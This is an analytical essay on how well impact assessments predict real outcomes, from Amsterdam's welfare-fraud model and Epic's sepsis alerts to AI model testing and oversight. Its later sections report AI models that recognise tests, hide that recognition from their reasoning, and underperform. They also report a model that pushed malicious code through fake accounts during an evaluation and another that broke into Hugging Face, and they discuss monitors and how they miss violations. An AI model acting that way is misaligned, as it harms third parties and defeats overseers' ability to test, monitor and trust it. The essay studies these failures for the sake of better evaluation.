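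The city published its forecast in the Algorithm Register, a national register of government algorithms. In the entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city predicted that the model would treat groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics, choose applications better and cause fewer unnecessary investigations. In an internal document, it estimated that the model could spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

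These predictions followed a data protection impact assessment, an AI impact assessment and a human rights impact assessment. Staff were trained not to rely too much on the model, and a flagged application would go through three employees in turn before anyone rejected it. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, asked the city to stop the project in March 2022, after three meetings. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that risk factors such as year of birth were discriminatory. The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council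 for it ever to agree. But the council's proportionality argument did not depend on emotion or on how well the model worked.

### Four ways to count wrongful flags

The city had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four measures, with these results for the original model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
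|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people who did not merit investigation | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Share of people not meriting investigation whom the model flags anyway | 25.86% | 43.88% |

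The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate and against non-Dutch applicants on the other three. Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate because it requires only the size of each group and the results for flagged people. The false positive rate also depends on how many unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong, and investigators rarely look at unflagged applicants.

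Even if a model wrongly flags the same share of each group, applicants who do not merit investigation can be more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants did not merit investigation. If a corrected model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would be fair by the city's measure. Among applicants who did not merit investigation, however, it would flag 26% of the Dutch and 35% of the non-Dutch.

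Bias can be reduced on one measure without increasing it on another, contrary to what Lighthouse Reports says. A perfect model would flag 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others, a smaller gap than the original model's, and would flag nobody wrongly. But a model that wrongly flags people cannot be equal on all four measures if the groups differ in how often their applications merit investigation, so someone has to choose among the measures, and that choice is partly political.

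### Before and after the correction

In a first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

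The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before automating a decision. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among cases that merited investigation, and did the reverse among cases that did not. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

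Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap in the false discovery rate and made parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often, fare worse compared with other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

### The live pilot

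The city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The city's account, on the research platform openresearch.amsterdam, conflicts with the journalists' account on all three predictions.

| Prediction | Lighthouse Reports' analysis | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| More equal treatment | The model wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often | Inconclusive |
| Better selection | Hardly any better than caseworkers | Appeared better than the old method |
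| Fewer needless investigations | More investigations in total | Fewer false positives |

The journalists' version of selection and needless investigations is better supported because they published the totals behind it. Those totals came from the city, which ran Lighthouse Reports' code on the real data because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Any comparison with caseworkers is also unreliable because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced selection by caseworkers during the pilot.

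The two accounts are easier to reconcile on equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports found that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A pilot of this size could therefore show a worrying difference without establishing whether the model was biased.

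The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city had made preventing discrimination a condition and could not be certain of meeting it. Earlier that month, De Zwart had recommended ending the project. The team wanted about another year of testing, but the city council agreed with the alderman in April 2024. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

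Stopping was reasonable, but it sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased. In a 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780* (City of Amsterdam), the alderman announced a trial that would add random checks to the checks prompted by suspicion. Random checks can also reveal errors among people nobody suspected, so they are a much better way to measure bias in human selection.

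### What the city could have known earlier

The excess of investigations was largely predictable. More than half the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applications in practice. If the true shares were exactly 50% and 7%, the starting odds that a case merits investigation would be about thirteen times lower among real applications than in the training data. A score of 0.56, which means a 56% chance in the training data, would then mean a chance of only about 9%. The city could have raised the threshold before the pilot, and Lighthouse Reports considers the problem easy to fix.

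The city could also have found the effect on parents earlier. Lighthouse Reports found it in data the city already had, but the city's bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children. An assessor who asked the Participation Council which groups to compare might well have heard about parents, since one of the council's longtime members had founded an organisation for women on welfare.

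By contrast, only new applications could reveal the reversal of the bias, perhaps because the applicants had changed since the first trial. Nobody has established its cause, and the data from before the pilot pointed the other way. But the city could have tested the corrected model on new applications without exposing applicants to real investigations. It could have repeated its first trial, with the model scoring applications in the background and staff checking the flags without consequences. A live pilot was necessary only to learn how staff and applicants would respond when flags led to real investigations.

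### Audits of environmental predictions

Smart Check is a single case, and journalists chose it because it was unusual. Environmental researchers have audited larger numbers of predictions. *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) compared predictions in developers' impact statements with later monitoring data. It included only predictions that were quantified, testable and important to the assessment, and found an average accuracy of 44% (standard error five percentage points).

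Buckley's accuracy is the ratio between the predicted and the actual impact, the smaller number divided by the larger, so the figure does not mean that 44% of the predictions were right. If a developer predicts 40 tonnes of a pollutant and the site emits 100, the prediction is 40% accurate, as it would be if the developer predicted 100 tonnes and the site emitted 40. This distinction is easy to miss in Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*, which gives Buckley's sample as 181 impact statements and describes the predictions simply as less than 50% accurate.

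Errors were also larger when impacts were worse than predicted. Accuracy averaged 33% in those cases, compared with 53% when the impact was as severe as predicted or milder. Impacts that were worse than predicted were thus typically around three times as large as predicted.

A British audit published in 2000, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, gives a more favourable picture. It followed up 865 predictions from 28 projects through site visits, interviews and documents. The auditors could check 488 of these and judged 383 (79%) accurate or nearly accurate. "Nearly accurate" is a much looser test than a ratio, and a prediction of a slight increase in noise, for example, has a good chance of passing it. The result therefore does not show that British forecasters were better than Australian ones.

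*A Retrospective View of the Quality of the Fauna Component* (Read, 1994) reviewed the impact statement for the Olympic Dam mine in South Australia after ten years of wildlife monitoring. The statement had recorded or predicted over 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species later found there, but it did less well on mammals, whose numbers were low and fluctuated sharply. This result shows how well the statement identified the species at the site, not how well it predicted the mine's effects on them. The percentage also doesn't account for species that were predicted but never found, so a statement listing every species in Australia would have scored 100%. An audit of artificial waterways in Western Australia (*Environmental auditing*) also had encouraging results.

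### Predictions that nobody could check

The British auditors could not check the other 377 predictions, or 44% of the total. The true success rate could therefore be anywhere from 44%, if all of these were wrong, to 88%, if all were right. The predictions they could check may also have been more accurate than the rest, since a developer who measures outcomes carefully may also forecast carefully.

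Some predictions are worded too vaguely to check. "Traffic noise may increase" is compatible with almost any outcome, whereas an auditor could test "noise at the nearest house will rise by no more than three decibels in the first year". But an auditor can't test even a precise prediction if nobody measured the noise before construction or afterwards, or if the developer built something different from the original plan. *Environmental impact assessment* (1991), a paper on marinas, recommended that authors state predictions as clearly as possible so that they can be checked. Canada's environmental assessment law of 1992 went further by providing for follow-up programmes, which, according to *Towards increasing the utility of follow up in Canadian EA*, must consider whether predictions were accurate.

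Canada's rules for AI do not require departments to compare the impacts they predicted with what happened. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to review and update their published assessments on a schedule and when a system changes. Most answers about effects are also too vague for such a comparison. For example, the immigration department wrote that its work permit tools would have "little to no impact" on applicants' economic interests, but did not state which losses would have proved this prediction wrong.

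A checkable version might read: "In the first year, applications that the tools do not approve will wait no more than ten days longer than before, and average waits for any two nationalities will differ by no more than three days." The department could test this from its own records if it had kept the earlier waiting times. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act does not require such numbers either.

Amsterdam's predictions were easier to test. They had no numerical margins, but each compared the model with the caseworkers, so the pilot's results could contradict them. An assessor should also record which safeguards a forecast assumes, because if a department predicts a harm and then prevents it, the forecast will look wrong even though the assessment served its purpose.

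### How many Canadian systems have a published assessment

Outsiders can check only the assessments that departments publish. When Canada's directive was new, the only published assessment was the Treasury Board's own, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* put the number at 22 by August 2024. At least three more have appeared since, bringing the total to at least 25. They cover a border agency's remote reporting programme (November 2024), facial recognition in passport applications (August 2025) and a virtual assistant that handles public servants' pay (Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay*, 2026).

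Canada's federal government has many more AI systems than published assessments. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems at 42 institutions in the first federal AI register, released in November 2025. Of these, 160 (about 39%) were in production and another 44% were in development. The number of published assessments is about 16% of the number of systems in production.

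This ratio does not measure compliance, because the directive covers only systems that help make decisions about clients. A chatbot that summarises documents for staff normally needs no assessment. The ratio also counts some assessments of systems with hand-written rules, which may not be on an AI register.

Das and colleagues report that 86% of the registered systems are for internal use. Some of these may still need an assessment, because a tool that government employees use to sort benefit claims, for example, affects claimants. The register does not show which systems fall under the directive. Before the register's release, Scassa suggested in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that each entry link to the system's assessment, and noted that "some" assessments were on the government's portal, as they should be. If each entry also stated whether the directive applied, anyone could count the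 missing assessments.

The Canadian government plans a second version of the register by the end of 2026 and reported substantial progress in June, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The plan calls for information on success metrics and on how departments identify and reduce bias. This information would also help with checking forecasts. Das and colleagues found that many entries in the first version described error-prone tasks, such as classifying or summarising documents, without mentioning any limitations.

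### What outsiders do with the files

Das and colleagues worry that registers make systems visible without helping anyone challenge them. Immigration lawyer William Tao's experience suggests that published assessments can help somewhat more, even when their predictions are weak. Tao uses them to follow systems that, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, can influence whether people may work legally, how risky officials consider their case, and whether they have to separate from a spouse or children.

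An assessment is useful to a lawyer mainly for its description of the system. The work permit tools cannot refuse anyone, for example, so a lawyer for a refused applicant would start with the officer's reasoning. If the client's problem is a long wait, the lawyer would look more closely at the rules that sent the application to an officer. Neither step depends on whether the department's forecast of "little to no impact" was correct.

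Lighthouse Reports was similarly able to find the effect on parents in Amsterdam because the city handed over its models and documentation at the first request, whereas other agencies had resisted for months or years. When a department has published nothing, a lawyer or journalist has no such documents to start from, and the people affected may not know that software played a part in their case.

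## How the tested system differs from the system in use

Amsterdam's fraud model led to more investigations than the city had expected, largely because a much smaller share of live applications merited investigation than in the training data. This kind of difference between test data and the data a system processes in use is called distribution shift. A sound test result can also mislead if people use the system in unplanned ways, the provider updates it, new tools make it more capable, or the model detects that it is being tested.

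### Sepsis alerts in unfamiliar hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who has sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 admissions in 2021 and got 0.63 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). Per 1,000 admissions, the model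 flagged about 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis (33%) and 159 patients without it, so 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Differences between patients explain only part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point out that the model used antibiotics as a predictor and that its developer did not compare its scores with a clinical definition of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so some of the model's measured accuracy came from the doctor's judgement. A 2023 study of nine hospitals in one network provides better evidence of distribution shift. The same model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals, so the variation must come mostly from the patients and from how each hospital treats and records them.

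Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. For each system, they chose the alert score that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Alert score that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
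|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

These results are close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 and much better than those of the first version, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four systems. But the alert score still doesn't transfer between hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's alert score of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model ranks patients best at MetroHealth, but an alert there is less likely to be right than at Oregon because fewer MetroHealth patients have sepsis.

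The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues excluded them because, in the first hour, the model gives no reliable score without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of the total.

The 2021 findings still matter in practice because more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. At that time, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version.

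### Uses nobody planned

Another of Epic's models, the Deterioration Index, predicts which patients will need intensive care or die. Epic built it before the Covid-19 pandemic, and researchers later tested it on patients with Covid-19. In two studies at Michigan, its AUROC was 0.79 and 0.80, about the same as Epic's own figure of 0.80 for ordinary patients. In a third study, of 500 patients, it was only 0.63. Epic's original result therefore held for Covid-19 patients in one place but not in another, and nobody could have known where it would hold without testing the model again.

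Epic's model for predicting which patients will return to hospital has a reported AUROC of 0.73. When researchers tested it on 467 patients who went home on intravenous antibiotics, its AUROC was 0.51, barely better than chance. Patel and colleagues correctly warn that studies of such selected patients are a biased measure of a model's general accuracy, but 0.51 is the relevant figure for a doctor who wants to use the model for exactly these patients.

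The AI Act requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would not have included a new disease. More ordinary unexpected events also cause problems. Ren and colleagues included unexpected use among the problems they considered in their study of medical AI recalls.

Even when staff use a system on the intended patients, they may use it for a different decision from the one the test measured. Suppose a hospital uses Epic's second version to decide whom to watch closely for the rest of their stay. According to Wong and colleagues, staff would have to evaluate between four and eight alerts for each real case. That rises to between 21 and 35 if they treat an alert as a warning of sepsis within 12 hours, and to between 24 and 69 if they treat it as a warning of sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*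 criticises most studies of such models for not validating them comprehensively, and notes that many assess them only patient by patient. Nurses who receive the alerts one at a time may find the model much less accurate than its headline figure suggests.

### When an update needs a new assessment

An update can make an old test result too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Epic's second sepsis model performed better than the first at all four health systems, so a hospital that judged the second model by the 2021 study would underrate it. But the update also changed what the scores mean. The Michigan researchers had used an alert score of 6 for the first version, but the second version caught 60% of sepsis cases there at a score of 14. A hospital that kept the old alert score after updating would get more alerts than it needed to catch 60% of cases.

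Regulators have to decide which updates matter enough for a new assessment.

| Rules | Change that triggers a new assessment | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A substantial modification: a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | A new conformity assessment |
| US device law | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use | A new submission to the FDA, unless an approved change plan covers it |
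| Canada's directive | A change to the system's functionality or scope | The department reviews and updates its impact assessment |

Both the EU and the FDA allow planned changes. In the EU, if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. An FDA change plan contains a list of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

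A fracture detector's plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new types of scanner, provided it still finds at least 90% of fractures in a fixed set of test images. The manufacturer could then release a retrained version that finds 91% without asking the FDA again, but the plan would not cover a version that finds 89%. When another manufacturer uses the detector as a predicate, it must compare its own device with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one updated under the plan. This rule removes one way for a chain of predicates to drift.

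The EU test depends more on interpretation. Suppose the provider of the imaginary CV-ranking tool retrains it, and it now finds 86% of suitable applicants instead of 84%, but the gap between the rates for suitable men and women grows from under three percentage points to six. The tool no longer meets the five-point limit in its standard. If a harmonised standard contained that limit, an unplanned update like this would probably be a substantial modification. Under internal control, however, the provider would make that judgement itself, and it might not recalculate the gap if the overall figure had risen. When a notified body has issued a certificate, the provider must tell that body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body assesses the change.

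Canada's duty covers many kinds of changes, but the questionnaire doesn't require an error rate, so a retrained model that made twice as many mistakes could receive the same impact level as before.

The FDA's approach gives the most protection because it ties each planned change to a test with a limit. It works best when the manufacturer controls the whole system. A company that builds its product on another developer's general-purpose model may not know what the next version will do better or worse, so it can hardly write a precise plan for switching to that version.

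### New tools for an unchanged model

A model can become more capable without an update if it is given better tools. In 2024, researchers at Princeton University asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to repair real faults in software. When they gave it only files that seemed relevant, it repaired 1.3% of the faults. When they gave it commands for searching, editing and running the code, it repaired 12.5%. Current models score far higher, but the comparison shows how much a test result can depend on the tools the testers provide.

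Small improvements at each step have a large effect on long tasks. If a task has ten steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it finishes the whole task about 11% of the time. If a new tool lets the model check its work and raises its success rate to 95% per step, it finishes about 60% of the time. A company could test the model before the tool exists, correctly find that it usually fails, and release it shortly before the tool makes it dangerous.

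The definition of substantial modification does not fit well when a customer finds a better prompt, because the customer hasn't changed the system that the provider assessed. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can still add safeguards or withdraw access later, but it cannot do this for a model whose parameters people have already downloaded.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is meant to allow for such gaps in advance. Apollo Research (2026) explains that the code requires elicitation that minimises the risk of a model deliberately underperforming, and safety margins that account for possible changes and for limitations in the assessment. The right margin is hard to choose. In Anthropic's exploit tests, software that prompted Mythos 5.1 to keep trying raised its average score by only 7%. A 20% margin would have been more than enough there but far too small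 for GPT-4 Turbo. Repeating tests when better tools appear is therefore safer than relying on a margin fixed at release.

### Models that recognise a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to do something forbidden.

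A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not mean that the model was deceiving its testers in 96% of cases. The figure also concerns only one kind of test, so it does not imply that results from other kinds, such as a medical accuracy test, are wrong. To know whether the model can tell tests from real work, researchers would also need to know how often it suspects a test during ordinary use. If that figure were also 96%, the model's suspicion would not help distinguish tests from ordinary use.

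The finding weakens good test results, including those behind Anthropic's "low" risk rating for Mythos 5.2. If a model nearly always suspects it is being tested, testers learn little about how it behaves when it does not. In 1,000 runs, there would be only about 40 in which the model did not suspect a test. Even if it behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour when it does not suspect a test could be as high as 7%. Those 40 runs may also be unusual in other ways, such as being shorter or easier.

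Testers have already reached this limit with an older model. Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not think the results provided much evidence, according to Anthropic's system card as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. That conclusion was better than a pass, since a model that was only being cautious because it suspected a test could have produced the same results as a well-behaved one.

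Researchers have to measure whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. Anthropic has tried this by having an investigator examine its models' internal activity during automated audits. Test awareness seemed to influence a choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Cheema points out that these figures don't show the direction or size of the effect. Awareness could lead a model to refuse, or to take a risk because no real person would be harmed.

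Asking the model whether it is being tested is not a reliable alternative. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that a question such as "Does this look like a test?" can signal that it is one. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview, reports that researchers who examined the internals of an earlier Mythos model found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without showing this in its written reasoning.

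Bad results remain informative even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test. In simulated versions of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their advice is sound because the same mistake can happen outside a test, and even during the July test the targets were real.

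XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the same kind of test, but that Anthropic and AISI, which both studied the incident, disagree on whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being evaluated. More tests of the same kind are unlikely to settle this. The experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* were divided on whether tests that stage a temptation provide meaningful evidence at all.

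### Use and incidents before release

AI companies let their own staff work with their most capable new models before customers can, so release is a late point to separate testing from use. Staff may give these models access to the company's code and research, which most customers could never do.

OpenAI's rules used to require most safeguards only for deployment. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company could not deploy a model with "High" capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework required safeguards during development only if the model reached the next level, "Critical".

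In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Rules that apply only above a certain level of capability generally have this weakness, because a developer that underestimates a model also omits the safeguards that might have revealed the mistake.

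Other organisations have had similar incidents. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its records involved an early version of Opus 4.6. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case during AISI's July test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real harm. Meta has also disclosed that a model reached real organisations during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

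OpenAI responded in August by requiring constant monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its most capable models. According to Constantin, the monitoring examines the model's internal activity at each token, the small unit in which it reads and writes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any such training of a frontier model. It describes full safety cases as a goal the company has not yet reached.

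In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal use and release, with reviews before the second and third stages. During research, the model stays in closed environments without live internet access, and a central system can stop its output within 35 seconds of an order. During internal use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For release, OpenAI adds protection against misuse by the public.

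The review before staff use has to rely mainly on evidence from closed environments, where a model may well detect signs that it is being tested. The review before release can also draw on records of OpenAI employees using the model for real work. This evidence is considerably better, but employees don't represent the public well, because they are skilled, they know roughly what the model can do, and few will try to use it for fraud.

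Neither review would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which occurred during testing. For that stage, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring. Being able to stop a model within 35 seconds helps only after someone has noticed a problem. If an alert took the full 30 minutes that OpenAI set as its target in August, the model could act throughout that time.

The EU AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

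### What only real use can measure

In a staged rollout, a developer gives a system to a small share of users, monitors the results, and expands access if they are acceptable. This can reveal failures that are too rare to appear in any affordable test. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations. A test with 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including such a case, while a rollout that produces 3 million has a 95% chance. Rollout conversations also come from real users, so the developer does not have to guess what people will ask.

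A rollout can also measure effects on people. A hospital group could switch on a sepsis model in a few randomly chosen hospitals and compare their death rates with those of hospitals still waiting for it. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, so it cannot show whether the alerts saved lives, even though it covered 227,091 visits.

As an intermediate step, hospitals can run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff. This measures the model's accuracy on current patients without letting its mistakes affect their treatment. But it does not show whether nurses would respond to the alerts or start ignoring them after repeated false alarms. A silent run may also be impractical once staff depend on a system. Wong and colleagues could not run both sepsis models silently because the hospitals needed at least one of them for patient care.

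Live alerts can distort measurements of a model's accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which Wong and colleagues counted as a sign of suspected infection, so the alert itself could make the prediction look correct. Early treatment can also prevent organ damage, making a correct alert look false. In this study, sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new model went live, which suggests that the distortion was small. Comparing hospitals with and without the model would be a stronger check, provided both groups identified sepsis without relying on doctors' orders.

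Real use also gives developers material for better tests. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It trained them to do better and built a monitor that follows the whole task, since an action that looks harmless alone may be part of an attempt to get around a restriction. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases from internal use in which the model had pursued misaligned actions. These cases really occurred, so they are more realistic than most tests, but they don't test how the monitor would handle new kinds of misbehaviour.

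In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues for releasing systems step by step to learn from real use, because theory and laboratory tests cannot predict every problem. OpenAI earns money from releases, but the argument is convincing for mild harms that the company can notice and correct. It is much weaker for a failure that could kill many people, since even one would be too many. For such risks, a developer has to rely on incomplete evidence from before release and keep the early stages small enough to limit the damage.

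Monitoring can also miss failures. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

A count of detected violations is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many the monitor misses. If it finds six violations and catches 30% of those that occur, the true number is probably around 20. Developers can estimate that rate by running the monitor on violations they already know about. UK AISI did this for a monitor that looks for cheating in its own evaluations, using examples that people had identified by hand. It still treats the monitor's counts as a minimum.

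## Who does the assessing and who can stop a release

Much of what the public knows about new AI models comes from the companies that sell them. An outsider who wants to check that information needs access to the model, the freedom to publish and a way to make the company act on a bad result, but few arrangements give one outsider all three.

The table compares five arrangements. Four are for general-purpose models: a voluntary review by the US government, two groups of internal evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the European Commission's supervision under the AI Act. The fifth is New York City's law on hiring software.

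| Arrangement | Who sets the criteria | Who tests | Access | Who may publish | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | Three federal departments, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) making the final determination | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | The government, but the benchmark is classified | The order makes nothing compulsory |
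| Evaluators at Anthropic | No fixed criteria; METR writes its own risk assessments | METR | About the same as Anthropic's own risk staff | METR, after redactions by Anthropic | Anthropic decides |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI and each evaluator agree on a scope | Four outside organisations | Whatever the agreed scope requires | The evaluators, after redactions and possible delays | OpenAI decides |
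| European Commission | The AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice | The Commission or experts it appoints | Documents, the model and, if necessary, source code | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | It can demand changes, restrict or recall the model, and fine the provider |
| New York City's hiring law | City rules prescribe the calculation | An independent auditor | Data from the employer or the tool's vendor | The employer must publish a summary | Nothing, since the law sets no limit on differences between groups |

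### The American review

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce two things. One was a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework with three steps:

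1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is above the threshold.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

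In the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order does not specify how long the partners then have the model before everyone else gets it.

A model cannot fail this review. A high score means the model is good at hacking, and the only consequence is that the developer may offer early access. The order does not require anyone to test the model's safeguards, knowledge of biological weapons or alignment. It also rules out using the review as the basis for a mandatory licence or permit. A company can therefore decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the agencies think of it.

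But the government has other powers, and it used them within weeks of the order. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes two cases. In mid-June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. At the end of the month, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners, and officials approved each user individually. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a threat to national security.

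The United States can stop a release in practice, but it has no published criteria for doing so. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking how it evaluates models and why it had restricted Anthropic. An export-control order is a poor substitute for a safety review because the government can issue one without publishing a test result that the company or anyone else could dispute.

### The case for secrecy and speed

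An official confirmed on 3 August that the White House's framework for testing AI models was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it. The White House presented it to more than ten large companies on 4 August but had not published it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

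*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, based on leaked details, that the plan exempts open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open models are less capable than the best closed ones, which limits the danger for now. But a developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have copied it, so a check before release would matter more for open models than for closed ones.

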